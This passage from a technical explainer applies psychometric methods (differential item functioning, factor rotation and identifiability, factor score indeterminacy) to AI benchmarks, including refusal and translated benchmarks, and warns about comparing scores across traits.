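On MMLU-Pro, the original order of a close pair predicted the new order little better than chance. WinoGrande was the exception, with no more reversals than under random selection. The overall rankings changed little, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families switched places.

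Family differences do not account for all of the extra reversals. On the four affected benchmarks, close pairs from the same family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often under low-DIF selection than under random selection. The excess for pairs from different families was 6.7 to 18 points larger. The low-DIF selection must therefore change something else about the test, though Zheng and Yang still found extra reversals when they matched the random selections for discrimination.

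The new order isn't necessarily the right one. If a family had an equal advantage on every item, the method would count that advantage as ability, and the family would keep its lead on any selection of items. The results do show that a lead of less than one percentage point between models from different families often depends on which items are in the benchmark.

### Matching agents on a narrower score

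*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compared developers on HarmBench, a safety benchmark that tests whether language models refuse harmful requests. The audit sorted the 81 models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse and applied the Mantel–Haenszel test to each of the 398 items. It set the threshold for DIF by simulating 5,000 response matrices that had none.

The test found DIF between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on 13 items. A second method, which used each model's exact estimate instead of bands, found DIF on 17. But HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. When the audit matched models separately on each kind of item, only 1 item showed DIF under the first method and 2 under the second.

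One explanation is that the three kinds of item measure different abilities. Another is that the narrower matching hid the DIF. If one developer's models had an equal advantage on all 100 copyright items, matching on the overall score would reveal at least part of it, but matching on the copyright score would count all of it as ability. The audit acknowledges that narrower matching can hide such differences between developers.

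The groups were also small, with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. Each band held an average of about seven OpenAI models and four Anthropic models, so the test could easily miss moderate DIF. Finding only one or two items with DIF is therefore weak evidence that the rest are invariant.

The audit also compared closed models with open-weight ones. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open-weight models 0.507, yet no item showed DIF under either method. A real difference in the tendency to refuse would produce this result, but so would an equal advantage for closed models on every item.

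### Translated benchmarks

Translation can make one question harder and leave another unchanged. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, studied two translated benchmarks. They gave 102 models the 250 school mathematics problems of MGSM in each of 11 languages, and 103 models the 400 questions of Global MMLU in each of seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They split Global MMLU into its six subject areas, which gave 53 response matrices across the two benchmarks, and fitted each matrix separately.

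The same models took every version, but a model may not have the same ability in Swahili as in English. Dhar and colleagues therefore used anchor items to put the Rasch difficulties for each language on the English scale. As anchors, they chose the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages, and they then tested the remaining items for DIF relative to English.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
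|---|---|---|
| Tested items with DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of the shift in difficulty | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both benchmarks, the average shift would change an item's pass rate by about 22 percentage points. Swahili had the highest share of items with DIF on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

These percentages leave out the anchors, the most stable quarter of the items. If all the anchors are free of DIF, the shares for the whole benchmarks are about 36% for MGSM and 24% for Global MMLU. But if translation into Swahili made every question harder by the same amount, the difficulty ranks would not change, and the added difficulty would appear as lower ability in Swahili instead of DIF. Comparing the translations with questions written in Swahili could help, provided the evaluator had other evidence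 that the two sets were equally hard.

The analysis also covers only difficulty. The items' discriminations agreed much less across languages than their difficulties did. On MGSM, an agreement index that runs from 0 to 1 was 0.185 for discrimination and 0.544 for difficulty. Dhar and colleagues concluded that they could not find anchors with stable discriminations. Some of the shifts in difficulty may therefore reflect differences in discrimination, which a Rasch model cannot represent.

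### People and language models

DIF analysis assumes that the items measure the same trait in both groups, which may not hold when comparing humans with AI systems. If people's answers to ten questions reflect one trait and language models' answers reflect another, no choice of anchors can put the two groups on a common scale.

Evidence from personality questionnaires suggests that items can favour one group of agents. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that gave a standard personality questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with statements regardless of content, even when two statements were opposites, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people. Yet the usual index of internal consistency sometimes appeared acceptable. If agreeing with every statement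 indicated more of the trait, a habit of agreeing would be indistinguishable from the trait itself. Including reversed statements exposes the habit because agreeing then raises the score on some items and lowers it on others.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 language models. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models, even though the questionnaires were designed to measure many human traits.

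The human factor structure of other questionnaires carries over better to language models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) measured how closely the pattern of factor loadings in language models resembled the human pattern, with 1 meaning the two were identical. On a questionnaire about work performance, the average similarity was 0.828, compared with 0.365 expected by chance. On one about work engagement, the average was 0.859, but chance alone would give 0.764, and only 27 of 37 models clearly exceeded chance. A high similarity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level expected by chance.

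These questionnaires ask for self-descriptions, whereas exam questions have correct answers, so exams may transfer better from people to language models. An evaluator can check this by fitting the factor structure separately to people's answers and language models' answers before looking for DIF in single questions. The check requires many language models that differ in ability, because a few nearly equal ones would provide little information about how the questions group together.

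## What if the items measure more than one ability?

When a family of models does unusually well on certain items, the items may have DIF, or they may draw on a second ability that this family has more of. To describe a second ability, a model gives each agent K abilities instead of one and each item K loadings, which play the part of discriminations. The log-odds of success become

ηᵢⱼ = λⱼ₁θᵢ₁ + λⱼ₂θᵢ₂ + … + λⱼKθᵢK + βⱼ

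where βⱼ is the item's intercept. Factor analysts call the abilities factors, and the two words mean the same thing here.

To see what the data leave open, put the abilities in a matrix F, with a row for each agent, and the loadings in a matrix Λ, with a row for each item. Apart from the intercepts, the log-odds are the product FΛᵀ. Now take any invertible K × K matrix G, and mix the abilities with G and the loadings with its inverse:

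FΛᵀ = (FG)(G⁻¹Λᵀ)

The product is the same, so every success probability is too. Cui and Xu (2026) point out in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* that G has K² free entries, so an analyst needs at least K² constraints to remove this freedom. Fixing the origin of each ability takes one more constraint, because the intercepts can absorb any shift. A single ability therefore needs two constraints, which fix the origin and unit of the 2PL. Two abilities need six, and four need 20.

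### Who leads on a factor?

Suppose agent A has abilities (2, 0) and agent B has (0, 2), so each leads on one factor. In the last column of the table, the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. The new factor 1 is (old factor 1 + old factor 2)/√2, and the new factor 2 is (old factor 2 − old factor 1)/√2. All intercepts are zero.

| | Original axes | Axes turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| A's abilities | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
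| B's abilities | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Loadings of item 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Loadings of item 2 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Loadings of item 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0) |
| A's pass rates on items 1, 2, 3 | 88%, 50%, 73% | 88%, 50%, 73% |
| B's pass rates on items 1, 2, 3 | 50%, 88%, 73% | 50%, 88%, 73% |

On the new axes, A and B tie on factor 1. If we turn the axes by 60 degrees instead, B leads on both factors, although A still does better on item 1.

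An agent can even score lower on a factor than another agent while doing better on every item. Suppose agent C has abilities (3, 3), which give it a 95% pass rate on all three items. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees the other way, factor 1 becomes the difference between the old factors, divided by √2. C then scores 0 on it and A scores 1.41, because this factor measures how uneven an agent's abilities are.

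The choice of axes doesn't change the predicted success rate on each item or the expected score on any stated mix of items. On a test with 80 items like item 1 and 20 like item 2, A's expected score is 80% and B's is 58%. With 20 items like item 1 and 80 like item 2, A's is 58% and B's is 80%. "A is better than B on this mix" is therefore an identified claim, but "A is better than B on factor 1" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the axes.

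Predictions for a new item don't depend on the choice of axes either. With two abilities, an item has three unknowns (two loadings and an intercept). If three agents' abilities don't lie on one line, their success rates on the item determine these unknowns, which then determine every other agent's success rate on it.

### Fixing the axes

One approach assumes that the abilities are uncorrelated across agents and have variance 1. These assumptions supply K(K + 1)/2 constraints and leave only rotations and reflections undetermined. Varimax (1958) then picks the rotation that makes the squared loadings on each factor vary as much as possible, so that each factor has a few large loadings and many small ones. Cui and Xu credit Rohe and Zeng (2023) with showing that varimax can consistently recover the loadings under mild distributional assumptions.

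Varimax returns the original axes in the example above. But if we double the loadings of item 3 to (1, 1), the basic version of varimax turns the axes by 45 degrees, and A's lead over B on factor 1 becomes a tie, even though neither agent has changed.

Abilities are often correlated, however. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone thought that requiring mental traits to be uncorrelated was as unnecessary as requiring height and weight to be uncorrelated. Oblique rotations, such as promax and oblimin, are also chosen to make the loadings simple, but they let the factors correlate. Only the K variances are fixed in advance, so the preference for simple loadings must determine the other K(K − 1) entries of G. This preference is a convention, like setting one agent's ability to zero.

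An analyst can instead assume that particular items do not depend on particular abilities, which fixes those loadings at zero. Cui and Xu determine exactly which patterns of zeros are enough. If there are K abilities and they may be correlated, at least K(K − 1) loadings must be zero. Each ability needs K − 1 items that do not load on it, and those items' loadings on the other abilities must be linearly independent. The simplest such pattern has one "pure" item for each ability, which loads on that ability and no other.

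With uncorrelated abilities, half as many zeros can be enough, but only if they are in the right places. For example, three items with loadings (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0) have the three zeros that three factors require, but a rotation turns them into (0, 1.15, 0.82), (0.71, 0, 1.22) and (1.41, 1.73, 0), with zeros in the same positions. The local rank test from the section on difficulty and discrimination would miss this problem because the two solutions are far apart.

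The choice of pure items also determines which agent leads on each factor. If items 1 and 2 are pure, A and B are again at (2, 0) and (0, 2). If items 1 and 3 are pure, A is at (2, 1) and B is at (0, 1), so they tie on factor 2. Item 2 then has loadings of −1 and 2, which may look odd but fit the same data. Data cannot refute the assumption that each factor has one pure item. Assuming two pure items on the same factor is stronger and testable, because the log-odds on one must then be a linear function of the log-odds on the other across all agents.

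### Four anchors for twelve benchmarks

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) used pure items to name the abilities of language models. They analysed 285 models from 170 families, treating each of 12 benchmarks as a single item. They modelled each ability as the sum of a family effect and a part that grows with the language model's size and its amount of training data. The benchmarks came from two versions of a leaderboard, and only 98 models had results from both.

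The Akaike information criterion, which falls as fit improves and rises with the number of parameters, was lowest with six abilities. But three of the six were highly correlated, and the criterion was almost as low with four, so Cai and colleagues chose four. They made MATH (mathematics), IFEval (following instructions), HellaSwag (common sense) and BBH (logical and linguistic puzzles) the pure benchmarks, each anchoring one ability. The prediction errors for models from families left out of the fit are little help in choosing the number of abilities. The average error was 7.9 percentage points with two abilities, 7.2 with three, 7.1 with four and 8.8 with five, each with a standard error of almost one point.

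Cai and colleagues then rotated the loadings in two ways to check the anchors. Each of the four anchor benchmarks loaded mainly on one factor under both rotations. Under promax, ARC and GPQA were possible replacements for HellaSwag and BBH. Under the other rotation, TruthfulQA and MuSR were possible replacements for IFEval and BBH. They refitted the model with each alternative set of anchors and report that the overall pattern of loadings stayed similar and that their conclusions about size and training data did not change.

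This check is better evidence for the names of the abilities than for the model. Four pure benchmarks supply 12 zero loadings, and fixing the four variances at 1 brings the total to 16 constraints, exactly the K² needed to identify the model. All three sets of anchors should therefore fit the data equally well, whichever benchmarks are really pure.

Some of the agreement also follows from the algebra. Because MATH is pure, its factor is the log-odds of success on MATH, up to an origin and a unit. MATH is an anchor in all three sets, so the effects of size and data on its factor cannot depend on the other anchors. When ARC replaces HellaSwag, however, the factor that HellaSwag anchored is now defined by a different benchmark, so similar effects on it are evidence that the two benchmarks measure much the same thing.

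### Uncertainty that remains after the axes are fixed

Fixing the axes settles what each factor means, but an agent's position on them may still be uncertain. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) examines this older problem, called factor score indeterminacy. The linear factor model explains an agent's p scores by K abilities and p errors, so there are K + p unknowns. The p scores cannot determine them all, even if every loading is known exactly.

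Suppose that the best estimate of an ability from the scores has correlation ρ with the ability itself. The ability, with variance 1, is then the sum of the estimate, with variance ρ², and a remainder that has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with every score. If we reverse the sign of the remainder, we get a different variable that satisfies the model equally well. The correlation between the two versions of the ability is

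ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

This is the lowest possible correlation between two versions, a result that goes back to Louis Guttman. If ρ² = 0.5, the estimate correlates a respectable 0.71 with the ability, but two versions of the ability may be uncorrelated.

Rotation mixes the abilities of all agents in the same way, and adding items does not remove it. Factor score indeterminacy moves agents relative to one another, but it shrinks as items are added. With one ability and standardized loadings of 0.5, the lowest possible correlation between two versions of the ability is 0 with three items, 0.6 with 12 and 0.94 with 100. A scale that estimates several abilities from a dozen benchmarks may still have a lot of this indeterminacy.

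In the 1980s, the statistician David Bartholomew argued that the problem is ordinary uncertainty about an ability given the scores, and that reporting this uncertainty resolves the problem. Peeters disagrees, but on either view an evaluator would want more items. Repeated runs of the same items help less, because they average out only the error that varies from run to run, not an agent's stable quirks on particular items.

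### Is one ability enough?

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using random subsets of items from six benchmarks. The table gives two of its measures. RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between items, so lower is better. AUC, computed on answers left out of the fit, is the chance that a structure scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

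| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A separate, uncorrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Benchmark abilities that depend on a general ability | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general ability plus uncorrelated benchmark abilities (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

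The bifactor structure does well on both measures. A model with a single ability predicts answers fairly well but does not capture something specific to each benchmark, while a model with separate, uncorrelated abilities omits what the benchmarks share.

The low AUC of the correlated structures is puzzling. Six abilities have only 15 correlations, which should be easy to estimate from 4,000 models, so the overfitting that Hardy and colleagues warn about in flexible structures seems unlikely to explain it. A problem in computing the models' abilities seems more likely than a real absence of correlation. Hardy and colleagues also found that some items remained correlated under all six structures, so even a general ability and six specific ones do not make the answers locally independent.

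A single ability fits safety benchmarks much worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the abilities of 134 language models on each of eight safety benchmarks, then factor-analysed the eight sets of estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77% and fitted well on a second fit index.

The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. After an oblimin rotation, refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness. OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, loaded on the refusal factor in the opposite direction from the other benchmarks. Models that refuse harmful requests more often thus tend to refuse harmless ones more often too, and in an average over the eight benchmarks the two tendencies would partly cancel out.

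The evidence against a single safety ability is strong, but the evidence for exactly three is weaker. Eight benchmarks have 28 correlations, and fitting three factors uses up 21 of them, leaving only seven restrictions to test. Two of the factors are also defined mainly by two benchmarks each, and one version of the test for the number of factors supported two factors instead of three.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, fitted two Rasch models to each pair of benchmarks, using results from 53 AI models. One Rasch model had a single ability shared by both benchmarks, and the other had a separate ability for each. They held out 20% of the answers and compared how well the two Rasch models predicted them. The table shows the average gain in AUC from separate abilities.

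| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both test knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both test reasoning | 0.016 |
| One tests knowledge, the other reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both test over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both test refusal | 0.021 |
| One tests refusal, the other over-refusal | 0.062 |

Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks give no more reason to model separate abilities than two reasoning benchmarks do, but this doesn't show that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability. If every agent is equally good at both, the agents lie along a line when plotted by knowledge and reasoning, and no data from them can separate the two. To separate them, an evaluator would need agents that are strong in knowledge and weak in reasoning, or the reverse.

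The large gain for refusal and over-refusal does not necessarily contradict Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who put both on one factor. A Rasch model gives every item the same positive discrimination, so it cannot represent one trait that raises some scores and lowers others. For this reason, Desai and colleagues reversed the scoring of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before pairing them with capability benchmarks. Without a similar reversal, refusal and over-refusal would seem to need separate abilities even if they were opposite ends of one trait.

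An extra factor may also reflect how a benchmark is scored. Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring type (language model or other) predicted the similarity of two benchmarks' rankings better than sharing a topic did. The three safety factors also divide by scoring method. Language models scored all four benchmarks on the refusal factor, string matching scored both benchmarks that define contextual harm, and other trained scorers were used for the two that define truthfulness. Rescoring the same responses with a single method would help show whether the factors reflect differences between the models or between the scoring methods.

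### What a single score means

An evaluator can fit a single ability to any data. If every agent takes every item, the fitted ability is a weighted summary of several abilities, and the weights depend on both the items and the agents.

Suppose a test has 80 items like item 1 and 20 like item 2, and the two abilities are uncorrelated across agents. A one-factor fit will then track the ability behind the 80 items almost exclusively and give the other 20 discriminations near zero. An evaluator who shortens the test by removing items with low discrimination would delete everything that measures the second ability. The plain average at least keeps the 80 to 20 weighting that the test's designer chose.

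The single score is riskier when agents take different items. Suppose A took only items 1 and 3, and B took only items 2 and 3. A's pass rate is 88% on item 1, B's is 88% on item 2, and both have a pass rate of 73% on item 3. The graph of agents and items is connected, and a Rasch model with equal abilities for A and B fits all four pass rates exactly. The model predicts an 88% pass rate for A on item 2, but the true rate is 50%. Capability scales that combine many benchmarks can make this error when some agents haven't taken every benchmark, and only testing agents on the items they haven't taken can reveal it.

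Linking separate fits also takes more shared items or agents. With K abilities, an analyst needs K shared items with linearly independent loadings, or K + 1 shared agents whose abilities differ in all K directions. That means one item or two agents for one ability, as in the 2PL, and four items or five agents for four abilities, before allowing for estimation error.

### Is a system better at one trait than another?

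When a model includes several abilities, researchers may want to compare them within one agent. *Dual Optimal* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rates language models on four traits, using an extended Rasch model that accounts for judges' severity. It averages empathy and creativity into a "Peer" score, averages resistance to flattery and trustworthiness into a "Dignity" score, and describes the results as comparable across dimensions.

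Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12.1 on Peer and 4.5 on Dignity, while GPT-4.1 scored 6.2 and 10.5. If the latent-trait model fits, the order of the two systems on each trait is meaningful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's higher score on Peer than on Dignity doesn't show that it is more of a peer than it is dignified, because each trait has its own rating criteria. We can add 8 to every system's Dignity score and make the Dignity criteria 8 units harder without changing any predicted rating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then score 12.5 on Dignity, above its Peer score.

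Standardizing both traits on the same agents does not solve this, because one standard deviation need not represent the same amount in each trait. Suppose the standard deviation across agents, in log-odds, is 2 for mathematics and 0.2 for truthfulness. On items that an average agent passes half the time, an agent one standard deviation above the mean on both traits would pass 88% in mathematics and 55% in truthfulness.

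Standardized scores also change when new agents join, as in the earlier example where a strong newcomer moved one system from 1.22 to 0. If the newcomer is that strong in mathematics but average in writing, a system that had 1.22 in both now scores 0 in mathematics and 1.41 in writing. The system now appears much better at writing than at mathematics, though its abilities haven't changed.

The same caution applies to the results of Cai and colleagues, who measure each ability in standard deviations of its family effects. Their estimated effect of training data is 0.77 on the MATH ability and 0.38 on the HellaSwag ability. This does not mean that data improves mathematics twice as much as common sense, because the two units differ. Comparisons within one ability avoid the problem, because changing the unit does not change the ratio of two effects. The effect of data is 1.8 times the effect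 of model size on the MATH ability and less than half of it on the HellaSwag ability, leaving aside a small interaction term.

Averages across traits depend on the choice of units, just as comparisons between traits do. If one agent leads another by 1 in empathy and trails by 0.6 in creativity, it has the higher average. Halving the unit of creativity doubles the deficit to 1.2, which reverses the order of the averages. An evaluator who wants a combined score therefore has to choose the weights openly, for example by stating how many items of each kind the score covers. To compare two traits within one agent, the evaluator can use the agent's success rates on two stated sets of items, or its rank among the same agents on each trait.
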